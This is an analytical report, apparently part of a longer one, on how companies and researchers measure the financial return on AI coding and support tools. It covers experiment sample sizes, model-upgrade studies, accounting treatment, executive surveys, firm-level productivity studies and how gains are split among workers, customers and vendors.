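Here σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much results vary by chance, and δ is the smallest effect the company wants to detect. The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded up. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of size δ, and the 2 allows for uncertainty in both groups.

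For an engineer who costs $150,000 a year, a 2% productivity gain covers a token bill of $250 a month. If the results of similar teams vary by 10% from week to week, detecting that gain takes 16 × 0.10² / 0.02², or 400 team-weeks in each group. With 20 teams of five engineers, 10 of those teams working without agents, the dental software company would need 40 weeks.

| AI spending per engineer | Gain that covers it at $150,000 a year | Team-weeks needed in each group |
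|---|---|---|
| $125 a month | 1% | 1,600 |
| $250 a month | 2% | 400 |
| $1,500 a month | 12% | 11 |
| $3,000 a month | 24% | 3 |

The output of real teams probably varies more. At JetBrains, an engineer's weekly commits were typically half or double that person's average. If engineers vary independently, the output of a team of five would vary by roughly 30%. Detecting a 2% gain would then take about 3,800 team-weeks per group, which the dental software company would need more than seven years to collect. Detecting a 24% gain would take only about 27 team-weeks. So a company that spends little on each engineer can't measure whether the tools pay for themselves, but one that spends up to Uber's cap could find out within a month or two.

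The formula also assumes that every team-week is independent evidence. If some teams are always faster than others, 40 weeks from the same ten teams contain much less information than one week from 400 teams. Comparing each team with its own earlier record removes much of this problem. Teams can also affect each other. If the teams with agents fill the review queue, the teams without agents slow down, and the tools look better than they are.

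Tests on customers can need even larger groups. Suppose the dental software company has 5,000 practices that each pay $10,000 a year, and 90% of them renew. For a yes-or-no result such as renewal, σ² is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. A feature that persuaded 20 more practices to renew would be worth $200,000 a year and raise the renewal rate by 0.4 percentage points. Detecting that increase would take 90,000 practices in each group. With 2,500 in each, the company could reliably detect only a feature that raised renewals by 2.4 points, or $1.2 million a year. It would also have to wait a year for every contract to come up for renewal. Uber could test a feature on far more customers and see the effect on bookings within days.

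Customer support is much easier to test. A manager can randomly assign customers to a chatbot or a person, then compare the cost and the share of problems solved. If a support team resolves 80% of its conversations, detecting a change of two percentage points takes about 6,400 conversations in each group, which a busy team handles quickly.

### What model upgrades and a suspension revealed

Researchers can study the effects of AI without asking people to give it up by using outside changes in which models are available. In November 2026, Hua studied the 19-day suspension of Claude Fable 5 and the releases of new Claude models. To see whether better models led to more finished work, Hua compared developers who switched models with developers who kept using another Claude model, in the week before and the week after each of six upgrades. Where both scores were available, the new models scored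 5 to 18 points higher than their predecessors on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of coding ability.

Developers who switched merged 2.4% more pull requests a week than those who didn't (95% interval: 4.9% fewer to 10.2% more). The share of pull requests that failed an automated check also hardly changed, with an estimated increase of 0.3 percentage points.

Hua concludes that higher benchmark scores did not lead to more finished work, but the interval for weekly pull requests is too wide to establish that. Judging by that width, the comparison would reliably have detected only a gain of about 11% or more. It could easily have missed an 8% gain, which on a salary of $150,000 would be worth $12,000 a year, far more than most companies pay for a better model.

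The study has other limits. Hua identified the model from pull request descriptions, and about 1% of the merged pull requests that developers made with Claude Code named it. The developers worked on public projects and chose when to switch, and people who switch early may be better at using new tools. One week is too short to learn what a new model can do. The study compares one model with another, so it can't show what AI adds over working without it.

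The suspension applied to everybody, so it avoids the problem of developers choosing whether to use the model. But Hua could not use it to estimate weekly output, because the way Hua sampled the comparison developers meant that their activity was falling throughout the period. The model's return was also a weak test, because only 27% of the former users' pull requests named Fable 5 in the two weeks after it came back, compared with 82% in the three days before the suspension. For the first week after its return, Anthropic let subscribers use at most half of their weekly allowance on it.

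Hua suggests that developers mostly give agents tasks that the older model can already do. The length of pull request descriptions and the share of new features barely changed after upgrades, which fits this. If so, a company that buys a better model will gain little until its staff start giving it harder work.

This kind of study would be even harder for a single company. Hua calculates that detecting a change of three percentage points in the share of pull requests merged within a week takes about 650 to 1,500 developers who switch at the same time, but the largest upgrade in the study had 458.

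### What companies do under the name "tokenomics"

Finance and engineering departments increasingly call this work tokenomics, a word that used to describe the supply of cryptocurrencies. *Token Economics* (Storment, 2026) defines it as metering AI use, attributing it and connecting it to business results. Storment now runs the Tokenomics Foundation, which launched in August with 30 members, including JPMorganChase, IBM and SAP. It was started by the Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects. Several other members sell software for tracking AI costs, so they benefit when companies worry about those costs.

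The new foundation plans a standard way to count the full cost of AI, including storage, databases and engineers' time as well as tokens. It also plans to measure value, starting with the share of work that AI completes without human involvement, compared with what the process costs today. That should work well for support questions or insurance claims. It would be much less useful for features, because an agent can build a feature on its own that no customer wants.

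Companies have mostly made more progress on the costs of AI than on measuring its value. According to the FinOps Foundation, the insurer MetLife described first seeing what it uses, then reducing the cost, then measuring the value. Deloitte reports that AT&T reorganised its AI agents so that some supervise others, and cut costs by 90% while its use rose from 8 billion to 27 billion tokens a day. Those figures don't show what the extra 19 billion tokens a day were worth.

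Dropbox, the file-storage company, has tried to measure whether its use of AI benefits customers. *Beyond code generation* (Okumura, 2026) describes four stages of measurement: whether staff use AI, how their work changes, whether AI contributes to finished code, and whether customers get useful features sooner. Dropbox added the later stages because it found that counting pull requests was no longer enough once AI had changed the amount and kind of work. Its internal coding agent, Nova, accounts for about one in 12 pull requests. Okumura gives no figure for the customer stage.

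Smaller firms rely more on judgment. At Elisity, the company with the "bionic head count", staff write a job description for each AI agent to justify "hiring" it, DePillis reports, and every new task that an engineer gives a model must get an evaluation. This makes someone state the expected benefit while the company can still decide not to spend the money. Revenium, which sells tracking tools, helps clients map their token spending to the number of features they ship. Features are a step closer to revenue than pull requests are, but counting them still measures activity.

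The FinOps Foundation estimates that databases, monitoring and other supporting systems often account for 40% to 60% of the cost of an AI feature that a company sells, such as a chatbot that answers patients' questions. A company that counts only the cost of tokens may think such a feature is profitable when it loses money on every customer. The foundation also recommends including the cost of failed attempts. If a chatbot costs 10 cents per question and resolves half of the questions, each resolved question costs 20 cents.

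### How accounting rules change the measured return

Accounting rules can change the reported return on the same tools because they determine when a cost reduces profit. A company that expenses a cost subtracts all of it from profit at once, while a company that capitalises it records an asset and subtracts the cost gradually over the asset's life. Crowe's *How To Account for AI Spend Under U.S. GAAP* (2026) notes that American accounting standards have no rule specific to AI, so companies apply older software rules.

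Kruger's *Accounting for AI Development Costs Under US GAAP* (2026) states that software customers use only over the internet generally follows the same rules as a company's internal software. Under those rules, a company can capitalise a token charge only if it can tie the charge directly to building a particular eligible project. Deloitte's *Accounting for AI Costs Associated With Internal-Use Software Development* explains that a company must expense the cost of maintenance, general research and training. If an agent builds a feature and investigates a fault in the same session, the company can capitalise the cost of building the feature only if reliable records separate the two tasks.

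Deloitte also says a company can't turn a general subscription into a project cost by dividing it among projects according to headcount or hours. The same applies to a prepaid minimum that the company doesn't expect to use up. In one of Deloitte's examples, a company pays $1 million for up to 5 billion tokens but expects to use only 600 million. It has to expense the fee, because it would pay the same amount however much each project used.

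The effect on a single year can be large. Suppose $100,000 of the dental software company's $300,000 AI bill qualifies, and the company spreads it over five years. First-year costs fall to $220,000, which is $200,000 expensed plus $20,000 of the asset's cost. If the tools bring in $200,000, the return for that year looks like −9% instead of −33%, although the company has paid the same cash. If it spends the same sum every year, the yearly cost is back at $300,000 by the fifth year, because it is then writing off five years' purchases.

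Accounting can also make the tools look worse. A company may capitalise engineers' pay for the time they spend directly on an eligible project. If it replaces $100,000 of that time with $100,000 of a general AI subscription, it has to expense the full amount in the first year instead of $20,000. First-year profit falls by $80,000, even though the company spent the same amount and built the same software.

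## What company accounts and surveys of executives show

The effect of AI tools on profit is hard to see in one company's accounts, because the accounting treatment can change the reported return and ordinary swings in sales can hide a small gain. Researchers can instead study thousands of companies, either by asking executives what AI has done to their business or by comparing the accounts of firms that use AI with those of firms that don't. Surveys can cover any industry and recent months, but executives have to guess what would have happened without AI. Accounts record actual results, but researchers get them a year or more late, so most studies that use them cover the years before coding agents spread.

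### What consultancies' surveys measure

Consultancies publish many of the best-known figures, and they disagree. KPMG's *Global AI Pulse* (2026) reports that 64% of 2,110 senior executives at large organisations see "meaningful business value" from AI. PwC surveyed more than 4,000 chief executives, and 56% had seen neither lower costs nor higher revenue from AI, according to AB magazine. McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people online between 4 May and 8 June 2026, and 37% credited AI with at least some of their organisation's operating profit (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, *The state of AI in 2026*, 2026).

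Much of the disagreement comes from how the surveys word their questions, with fewer people answering yes the closer a question comes to profit. An executive can see "meaningful business value" in quicker reports or happier staff. PwC asked about costs and revenue, and at most 44% of the chief executives it surveyed had seen either improve. McKinsey asked about profit, and the share reporting a gain was lower still. The surveys reached different people, so the comparison is loose.

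McKinsey's 37% was about the same in 2025, although the share of AI-using organisations that had moved beyond pilot projects rose from 38% to 44%. A yes-or-no question can miss growth, since a company whose gain rose from 0.1% of profit to 3% is counted the same way in both years. But the share of respondents who credit AI with at least 5% of operating profit and call its impact significant was about 6% in both years, so there is no sign that small gains have been growing into large ones.

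More than a quarter of the respondents who described their own use of AI were middle managers or staff without a management role, who rarely know what affects operating profit. They know more about their own work, and 80% of respondents said AI had made them more productive. But developers in METR's early-2025 trial also said AI had made them more productive, when it had slowed them down.

Respondents reported more gains in single departments than across the whole company. Among those whose organisations use AI in supply chain management, 41% reported lower costs there. The figure for software engineering was 33%. Most of the cuts were 10% or less. Such savings can be consistent with the weaker figures on profit. If a department accounts for 3% of a company's costs and AI cuts that department's costs by 5%, the company's total costs fall by 0.15%. A department can also report a saving when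 its staff have only moved to another team's payroll.

McKinsey's advice to redesign work rests on the 6% of respondents, about 100 people. Nearly three-quarters of them said their organisations had fundamentally redesigned how they work, compared with about a quarter of other respondents, according to ICTbusiness' *AI Adoption Outruns Financial Returns* (2026). McKinsey picked this group by its results, so the comparison can't show that redesign produced the profit. Successful companies have more money to spend on redesign and better managers to carry it out. The randomised experiment on startups is much better evidence for the same advice. McKinsey also sells help with redesign, so it benefits from a finding that AI works but most companies use it badly.

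People who answer consultancies' surveys about AI probably work for companies that are unusually keen on it. Nearly nine in ten of McKinsey's respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one part of the business. The US Census Bureau surveys 200,000 businesses every two weeks. In its October figures, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, as did 23.8% of firms with 20 to 49 (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). Some of the difference between the two surveys arises because the Census Bureau asks about the previous two weeks. McKinsey's sample also over-represents large companies, with 36% of respondents working for organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue.

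### A survey of nearly 6,000 firms in four countries

Central bank surveys have better samples. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports senior executives' answers to the same questions at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Central banks run three of the four national surveys, and Macquarie University runs the Australian one. The American and British teams recruit executives by telephone, check who they are and do not pay them. Executives in these panels regularly report their sales and staffing, and over ten years the American and British answers have closely tracked national statistics.

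On average, 69% of the firms used some form of AI. Over the previous three years, 89% had seen no effect on labour productivity, defined as the volume of sales per employee, and more than 90% had seen no effect on employment. The average gain in productivity was 0.29%. Executives expected AI to raise productivity by another 1.4% over the next three years, with forecasts of 2.3% in the United States and 0.9% in Germany.

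The averages are less precise than they look because executives chose among five answers, from a large fall to a large rise, with 5% separating small changes from large ones. The researchers scored a small rise as 2.5% and a large one as 7.5%. Since 89% of firms reported no change, an average of 0.29% means the other 11% had an average gain of about 2.6%, so most of them presumably chose "small rise". The answers don't show whether those firms gained 0.5% or 4%.

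The survey also mostly predates coding agents. The executives answered between November 2025 and January 2026, shortly before most of Uber's engineers started using Claude Code. They could choose from a list of technologies that included text generation, machine learning and robotics, but not agents. Text generation was the most common choice, at 41% of firms, and the executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. The three-year window also starts around the time ChatGPT first appeared. The results are therefore good evidence that chatbots and earlier AI had changed little at most firms by the end of 2025, but weak evidence about what companies have bought since.

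Heaton (2026), a technology adviser, reports in *Half a per cent in three years* that the Bank of England's November report put the gain at around 0.5% over three years, up from an average of between 0.24% and 0.29% in the earlier survey of the same panel of British firms. If the Bank scored the answers in the same way, about one firm in ten moving from "no impact" to "small rise" would be enough to explain the increase. The Bank puts AI's contribution at 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year since early 2024. British executives had forecast 1.9% over three years, or about 0.6 points a year, so AI's contribution would have to grow to several times its current size to match their forecast.

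Executives may be too optimistic about AI even if they forecast their business well. Yotzov and colleagues found that the panels' predictions of sales and employment a year ahead closely matched what happened. But executives can predict total sales from orders and past trends, while the part due to AI never appears as a separate figure. As a rough check, 32% of respondents to McKinsey's 2025 survey expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce within a year, and only 14% in the 2026 survey said it had. The two surveys may have reached different people.

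### Why finance chiefs report two different gains

Finance chiefs should know more about revenue than most managers. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed 734 financial executives near the end of 2025. They work at Duke University and the Federal Reserve Banks of Atlanta and Richmond. They asked how much AI had changed output per worker, and the average answer was 1.8% for 2025. They also asked how much AI had changed revenue and how much it had changed employment, and worked out a second figure:

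implied productivity gain = revenue growth due to AI − employment growth due to AI

Revenue per employee grows by roughly the growth in revenue minus the growth in employment. If AI raises a company's revenue by 1% and reduces its staff by 0.5%, revenue per employee rises by about 1.5%. On this measure, the average gain in 2025 was 0.6%, a third of the gain the same executives reported directly. At firms with fewer than 500 staff, finance chiefs said AI had raised revenue by 0.54% and left employment almost unchanged, but had raised output per worker by 1.67%.

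The lower figure relies on finance chiefs' own estimates of how much of the change in revenue and employment was due to AI, although Fortune (2026) described it as coming from the companies' "actual revenue and employment data". The gap therefore shows that executives gave inconsistent answers, not that their companies' accounts contradict them.

Baslandze and colleagues think the main cause is delay. Staff may finish tasks faster while the company is still learning how to sell the result, or improve quality in ways customers don't yet pay for. The researchers point out that the gain finance chiefs reported for 2025 was close to the 1.8% gain implied by their forecasts for 2026. That fits a lag of about a year, but both figures come from the same people, and the second is a forecast. If the researchers repeat the survey and the implied gain for 2026 is near 0.6% again, delay will look much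 less likely.

Other explanations could also account for the gap. Some of the extra output may not sell, like the dashboards that nobody would have built by hand. Firms may pass their savings on to customers through lower prices, which holds revenue down while output rises. Finance chiefs may also overestimate how much faster their staff work, as developers in METR's trial overestimated their own speedup.

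The answer categories could also create part of the gap. Executives chose either "little to no change", which the researchers counted as zero, or a range such as 1% to 5%, which they counted as 3%. A finance chief who thinks AI raised output per worker by 1.5% and revenue by 0.7% would be recorded as reporting 3% and zero. Baslandze and colleagues got similar results when they converted the answers into numbers in other ways, but no conversion can recover differences within a category.

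Even the lower figure would pay for the tools at a typical firm. The median company in the sample had revenue of $46 million and planned to invest $35,000 in AI in 2026, according to the paper's *AI Survey Appendix*. A 0.6% revenue gain would be $276,000, so keeping 13 cents of each extra dollar would cover the AI spending. This assumes that the finance chief correctly estimated a change in revenue that nobody could observe directly.

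In the study, firms that invested in AI had larger implied gains than firms that didn't, but among those that invested, higher spending went with only slightly larger gains. Firms that rated developing products or reaching customers as a very important aim of their AI investment had implied gains about 0.8 percentage points higher in 2025, while an aim of cutting labour costs made no clear difference. Firms with good products to develop may have grown faster even without AI.

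### What "no measurable impact" rules out

Executives who report no impact may mean that they looked and found nothing, or that any effect was too small to notice. Suppose the dental software company, which takes in $250,000 per employee, spends $200 per employee on AI in a year, and AI earns or saves it $2,000 per employee. The gain is ten times the cost but only 0.8% of revenue. A new contract or a lost customer could move revenue by more than that, so the company's executives might honestly answer "no impact".

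Executives would give the same answer, "no measurable impact", if the tools had earned nothing or if each employee had wasted $2,000 worth of time. The answer rules out only effects that are large compared with a company's usual ups and downs. It is much more informative about software companies that spend up to Uber's cap, because they need a noticeable gain to break even.

### Which trades report gains

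The largest gains are in industries where staff work mainly with text, data or code. In the four-country survey, British firms in information and communications reported a gain of 0.8% over three years, and professional and scientific firms reported 0.5%. Information and communications firms expected another 2.8% over the next three years, and administrative and support firms expected 2.5%. Hotels, restaurants, builders and leisure businesses expected much less. American finance chiefs gave similar answers, implying expected gains of more than 2% in 2026 in finance and high-skill services.

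These rankings are the best available guide to how well the evidence on software applies to other work, and they suggest that the software evidence overstates the gains elsewhere. But the rankings are based on what executives believe, and managers may be quicker to credit AI in the trades ranked highest, where staff use it most and hear most about it. British national statistics have not confirmed the ranking. Heaton writes that productivity in the sector best placed to benefit "has not broken out".

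The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) reports that companies increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity on earnings calls, although AI's effect isn't clear in aggregate data. Executives choose what to say on these calls and want to impress investors, so the trend is better evidence of what investors want to hear than of how much AI has added to profits.

### Studies that use accounts and official records

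Studies based on company accounts don't rely on executives' estimates of AI's effect, but researchers still have to work out what caused the differences between firms. The largest estimated gain, a 4% rise in labour productivity, comes from a Bank for International Settlements working paper on firms in the European Union and the United States. According to *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), which classifies studies of companies' AI use, the researchers matched an investment survey to company accounts for 2019 to 2024 and found the gain concentrated in large firms.

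The 4% gain estimated from company accounts is more than ten times the 0.29% that executives reported. Part of the difference is that the executives' average includes firms that don't use AI. If the whole gain belongs to the 69% that do, their average is about 0.4%, still about a tenth of the estimate from accounts. Executives may miss gains that build up slowly across a company. But adopters may also have invested in better software and data at the same time, and researchers can't easily separate the effects of those investments from the effect of AI.

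The two kinds of study also differ on where the gain comes from. The working paper attributes it to more capital per worker. Baslandze and colleagues found that capital explained only about 15% of the gains that American finance chiefs expected, because most firms rent AI through subscriptions. The 4% gain therefore probably reflects machines, data systems and software that firms bought and kept more than the metered tools they pay for today.

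*The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026), published in October by the chambers of commerce association Eurochambres, finds that higher AI use between 2021 and 2025 was associated with higher labour productivity, after allowing for lasting differences between the groups it compares. The association was strongest for image recognition and process automation, which have little to do with coding agents. It doesn't show that AI raised productivity, since productive businesses may find it easier to adopt AI.

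*From the firm- to the application-level* also lists two older studies. Czarnitzki, Fernández and Rammer (2023) found that German firms using AI in 2018 were more productive, but could show only an association. A French study from 2025 found that AI use made a firm's productivity growth more volatile, mainly among firms that bought AI instead of developing it. Gains and losses are both larger when growth is more volatile, so a firm that buys AI has less reason to expect the average result.

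| Study | Firms | Last year of data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czarnitzki, Fernández and Rammer | Germany | 2018 | AI users were more productive |
| French study | France | 2019 | Productivity growth was more volatile, mainly among buyers |
| McElheran and colleagues | American factories and firms | 2021 | Losses at first, then faster growth among survivors |
| Bank for International Settlements working paper | European Union and United States | 2024 | Labour productivity 4% higher, mainly at large firms |
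| Yu and colleagues | Large listed American companies | 2025 | Higher margins among the deepest adopters, no link with revenue per employee |

Only Yu and colleagues have data from the period of coding agents, and they used annual reports to measure AI use of all kinds. The studies most directly about coding tools measure activity instead of money. Chen and Stratton (2026; also listed in *From the firm- to the application-level*) used 200 million recorded work events to follow firms before and after they adopted Copilot and Cursor. They found moderate gains in code activity and completed tasks, without a loss of quality.

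*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), which uses newer American survey data, also found that firms performed better when they used AI in more parts of their business. Two-thirds used it to support staff in their tasks, and only 2% had cut employment because of it. Good performance could be the cause of wider AI use, since a firm that is doing well can afford to try AI in more departments.

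Share prices rise with AI use as well. Yu and colleagues found that technology companies with more advanced AI had a higher Tobin's q, which is a company's market value divided by the cost of replacing its assets. Yotzov and colleagues cite a study that found companies whose staff do work that AI could affect gained 5% in value relative to others within two weeks of ChatGPT's release. That rise reflects what investors expected, since no company could have earned anything from ChatGPT in two weeks.

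Some of the conflict between studies comes from differences in how they identify firms that use AI. Babina (2026) argues in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact* that measures of AI use capture different things, including whether a firm invents AI or uses it, and whether it builds its own or pays someone else. A study that identifies AI firms through their job adverts will mostly find companies that hire specialists to build it. An insurer that buys 500 Claude Code licences but hires no such specialists would count as a non-user. Results for companies that build AI are therefore weak evidence about companies that only buy it.

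### Experiments that measured sales

Random assignment avoids the problem that successful firms adopt AI first. The experiment on 515 startups is the strongest study with a result on revenue, but both groups had AI tools, so it measures the effect of using the tools better rather than of having them. The Chinese medical-device company's sales data have a similar limit because everyone there kept access to the assistant.

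The experiment on startups was also too small to reliably detect an ordinary gain in revenue. With about 257 firms in each group, the smallest effect it could reliably detect was, by a rule of thumb, 4 × σ / √257, or a quarter of a standard deviation. Revenue varies enormously among young startups, so only a very large effect could stand out, and a few unusually fast-growing firms can make the effect look that large. The size of the revenue gain is therefore much less certain than the finding that the trained group used AI in more ways.

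Experiments on specific tasks are easier because a researcher can measure each worker many times. Yotzov and colleagues cite large gains for customer support staff at a software company and for people given writing assignments. Those studies measured work done, which a firm would still have to turn into sales or savings.

A trial that gave AI tools to some established firms but not others would need to be very large if annual revenue growth typically varies by, say, 20 percentage points between firms.

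| Effect of AI on revenue | Firms needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 4% | 400 |
| 1.5% | about 2,800 |
| 0.5% | 25,600 |

If Yotzov and colleagues had assigned AI at random among the nearly 6,000 firms in their sample, they could have reliably detected a gain of about 1.5% but would probably have missed one of 0.29%. Comparing each firm with its own past would help, but profit usually varies more than revenue, so a trial measuring profit would need even more firms. Even a well-run trial could find no statistically significant effect from tools that pay for themselves many times over.

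### What national figures can show

National statistics cover every firm, but so far they show little effect from AI. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), staff economists at the Federal Reserve Board, conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effect on American productivity growth appears to be small. They did most of the analysis in June 2026. They think the recent rise in productivity growth probably has causes that predate widespread use of generative AI, and that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Forecasts vary widely. Yotzov and colleagues cite one estimate that AI will raise American total factor productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, and another that generative AI could add 1.5 percentage points to labour productivity growth every year.

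A company can't tell from a national figure whether its own spending pays. If AI raised productivity by 0.5% across the economy, every firm might have gained 0.5%, or firms producing 5% of output might have gained 10% while the rest gained nothing. Profit and national productivity can also move separately. If the dental software company uses agents to win customers from a rival with an equally good product, its profit rises, but the country produces no more. If every company in the market builds better software and competition keeps prices down, dentists get more for their money and national productivity can rise, but none of the companies earns more profit.

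## Who gets the gain when profit does not rise

Customers can get some of the gain from AI tools, but staff may also keep part of it through easier workdays, and the AI vendor may take part through the price it charges. Some may also be lost to work that nobody needed. A company's profit can therefore stay flat even if the tools work as well as their supporters say.

### The payroll arithmetic

Suppose a company has 100 engineers. Each costs $330,000 a year, the median package at Uber, and uses two AI tools up to Uber's spending cap. If staff, prices and sales stay the same, profit falls by the full AI bill of $3.6 million, however good the extra work is.

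| Engineers | Tools | Payroll | AI bill | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | No | $33 million | none | $33 million |
| 100 | Yes | $33 million | $3.6 million | $36.6 million |
| 111 | No | $36.63 million | none | $36.63 million |
| 90 | Yes | $29.7 million | $3.24 million | $32.94 million |
| 80 | Yes | $26.4 million | $2.88 million | $29.28 million |

If the company would otherwise have hired 11 more engineers, the tools roughly pay for themselves. Its costs are still $3.6 million higher than last year because avoided hires don't appear in its accounts. Cutting ten existing engineers also covers the bill, and that saving does appear. At a more typical $250 a month per engineer, the bill is $300,000, and avoiding one hire covers it.

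The Belfer Center's *The AI Value Levers*, which draws on 30 interviews with executives, makes the same distinction between lower costs and more output from the same wage bill. The accounting firm Aprio intends to grow without adding people. Its AI programme costs $300 million over five years and frees about 20,000 additional hours every four months. If the programme frees 20,000 hours in each period, Aprio pays $1,000 per hour freed. If each period adds 20,000 hours to those already freed, the five-year total is 2.4 million hours and the cost is $125 an hour. Either way, Aprio needs new clients to fill the freed hours.

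### Where the saved hours go

The best evidence on saved time comes from Denmark. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) links a late-2024 survey of 25,000 workers to official records of their pay and hours. The workers came from 11 occupations that AI could affect strongly, including software development, accounting, law and teaching. The paper compares how pay and hours changed for chatbot users and similar non-users after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

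They found no change in either, and their estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%. Users whose employers encouraged chatbots did earn about 9% more than non-users, but they already earned more before ChatGPT existed. Even people who used chatbots daily, or said they saved more than an hour a day, saw no difference in pay.

About 85% of users moved the time they saved to other tasks, about 30% spent more time on the task AI had sped up, and fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure. Some of the other tasks existed only because of AI. In workplaces that promoted chatbots, about 17% of users had taken on new kinds of work. Of the new AI-related tasks workers described, 35% involved checking AI output or making sure its use followed the rules. Even among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% reported extra work, mostly from dealing with pupils' use of AI.

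Employers therefore seem to have kept the hours without paying more for them. An earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), put the average time saving at 3%, or 72 minutes in a 40-hour week. Chatbots could still have raised pay by up to 2%, which would have given workers part of such a gain, but 97.7% of users said that chatbots had not affected their earnings. The study can't show what the hours were worth to employers, because its company financial records end in 2022. It also ends before coding agents became common.

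Workers may still gain by changing occupations. Chatbot users were more likely than non-users to move to a new occupation, and the earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than other employed Danes' earnings. People often change occupations for better pay, so chatbots may explain little of that difference.

Coding agents also seem to change what work people do. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* reports that 44 staff at JetBrains described something they had done in the past month only because they had an agent. Just one said the work would have happened anyway, but more slowly.

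Individual estimates of saved time leave out the time colleagues lose dealing with AI-written material. In the same survey, 55% of the 299 people who answered a question about this had dealt with material from colleagues that they suspected AI had written, and the average time lost was 1.6 hours a week. If that average applies only to the people affected, a team of 100 loses 88 hours a week, or about 2.2 full-time jobs. At $330,000 per job, that adds about $726,000 to the $3.6 million AI bill.

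### Longer and denser days

Output per employee can also rise because people work longer. Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *AI and the Extended Workday*, used diaries from 2004 to 2023 in which Americans each recorded one day in 15-minute steps. They scored each occupation's exposure to AI by comparing its tasks with the text of AI patents, and left out the technology sector. After ChatGPT appeared, the workweek in occupations at the 75th percentile of exposure lengthened by 3.75 hours relative to occupations at the 25th percentile.

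That is a large effect for a period with only one full year of ChatGPT, and the study measured how much AI could affect a job, not whether anyone used it. The Danish study measured use and found no change in hours. Both results could be right if people do the extra work unpaid in the evening, which a diary would include but payroll records might not. But the effect may also come from something else that happened to American office jobs in 2023.

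Software teams show similar signs. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* describes research from the University of California, Berkeley, at an American technology company where staff took on more tasks, worked faster and put in more hours after adopting AI. The company did not require anyone to use it, but people began writing prompts during lunch and meetings. The article also cites Multitudes, which sells tools for tracking engineering teams. Among more than 500 developers, merged pull requests rose by 27.2% and commits outside normal hours by 19.6%, though Multitudes did not prove that AI was the cause. At the company that told its engineers to double their output, extra working days explained at most a fifth of the added pull requests, according to *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*.

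Longer working days make AI tools look more productive than they are. An engineer who produces 10% more in 5% more hours has become only about 5% more productive per hour. A company doesn't pay for the extra hours if staff are on fixed salaries, so those hours can raise profit as long as customers pay for the result. The company may lose money later if tired engineers make mistakes or leave.

### When rivals buy the same tools

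In the example above, suppose the tools let 80 engineers do the work of 100. The company's costs fall by $3.72 million, and if no competitor has the tools, it can keep all of that as profit. If its rivals buy the same tools, one of them may cut prices to win customers, and the others then have to match it. Prices can keep falling until customers get the whole $3.72 million and profit is back where it started.

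The spending has still paid off. Without the tools, the company would have had to match the lower prices at its old costs, and its profit would have fallen by $3.72 million. It spent $2.88 million on AI and avoided $6.6 million of payroll, a 129% return that does not show up in a comparison with last year's profit.

When companies charge by the hour, customers can get the gain even without competition. If a law firm bills $400 an hour and AI cuts the work on a contract from eight hours to one, the fee falls from $3,200 to $400. To make up the lost revenue, the firm has to find seven more hours of work or start charging a fixed price.

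There is little direct evidence that customers are getting the gain. Jiang and colleagues found that working hours grew most where workers had little bargaining power or their employers faced strong competition. They conclude that in such markets the gain goes to firms or consumers instead of workers, but they infer this from hours and did not track prices. Customers can also gain through better products at the same price, which is even harder to measure. The flat use of new apps suggests that extra output doesn't always benefit customers.

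### A growing bill and the vendor's share

Economists call it the Jevons paradox when people spend more on something as it gets cheaper. William Stanley Jevons observed in 1865 that coal consumption had soared although steam engines had become more efficient. Rogelberg cites a Bain estimate that token costs halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while the number of tokens that companies used grew by 450%. Paying half the price for 5.5 times as many tokens makes the total bill 2.75 times as large.

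Falling prices probably explain only part of that growth. Companies were also replacing chatbots with agents, which use far more tokens per task, and would have made some of that switch at the old price. Whatever the cause, if the 80 engineers double their AI spending to $5.76 million, the company's $3.72 million gain shrinks to $840,000.

Spending more on tokens is worthwhile if each extra token earns more than it costs. The risk is that engineers who never see the price have no reason to stop until the next token is worth nothing to them. Uber now shows its engineers the price as they work.

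Vendors can take part of the gain by charging companies more than individuals. Willison uses about $1,000 of tokens a month at list prices from each of Anthropic and OpenAI, but pays each of them $100 under an individual plan that larger companies can't buy. A team of 100 with the same habits would pay $2.4 million a year at list prices, against $240,000 on individual plans. The difference isn't all profit for vendors, since Willison describes the individual plans as subsidised and large customers often negotiate discounts. Buyers who can move routine work to cheaper models also limit how much vendors can charge.

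Rogelberg reports that the profit margins of the "Magnificent Seven", a group of large technology companies that includes Nvidia and Microsoft, rose from 15% to 25% between early 2023 and early 2026. Margins at the other S&P 500 companies grew by only 10%. This is weak evidence that AI sellers are getting most of the gain, because the seven companies also earn money from phones, advertising and cars, and their AI sales include chips and cloud services that they sell to each other.

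### Turning saved time into job cuts

A company can turn savings from AI into profit by cutting jobs or hiring fewer people. Rice and Guerrini (2026), in *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*, looked for such changes in employment at listed companies around the world. They counted a company as an adopter once its managers had said on two consecutive quarterly earnings calls that it was using AI, and matched 1,296 adopters with similar companies that had not adopted it. Since late 2022, employment has grown about 0.7 percentage points a year more slowly at the adopters than at the matched companies.

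For a company of 100 people, that is less than one job a year. At $36,000 per engineer, it would take more than 15 years to avoid 11 hires. Most companies spend far less. American firms planned to spend $2,068 per employee on AI in 2026, or about $207,000 for a company of 100. At $150,000 per job, two years of slower hiring would cover that. Revenue per employee and profit margins also improved at the adopters, but both results were only marginally significant, and the adopters' margins had begun to diverge from the other companies' before adoption.

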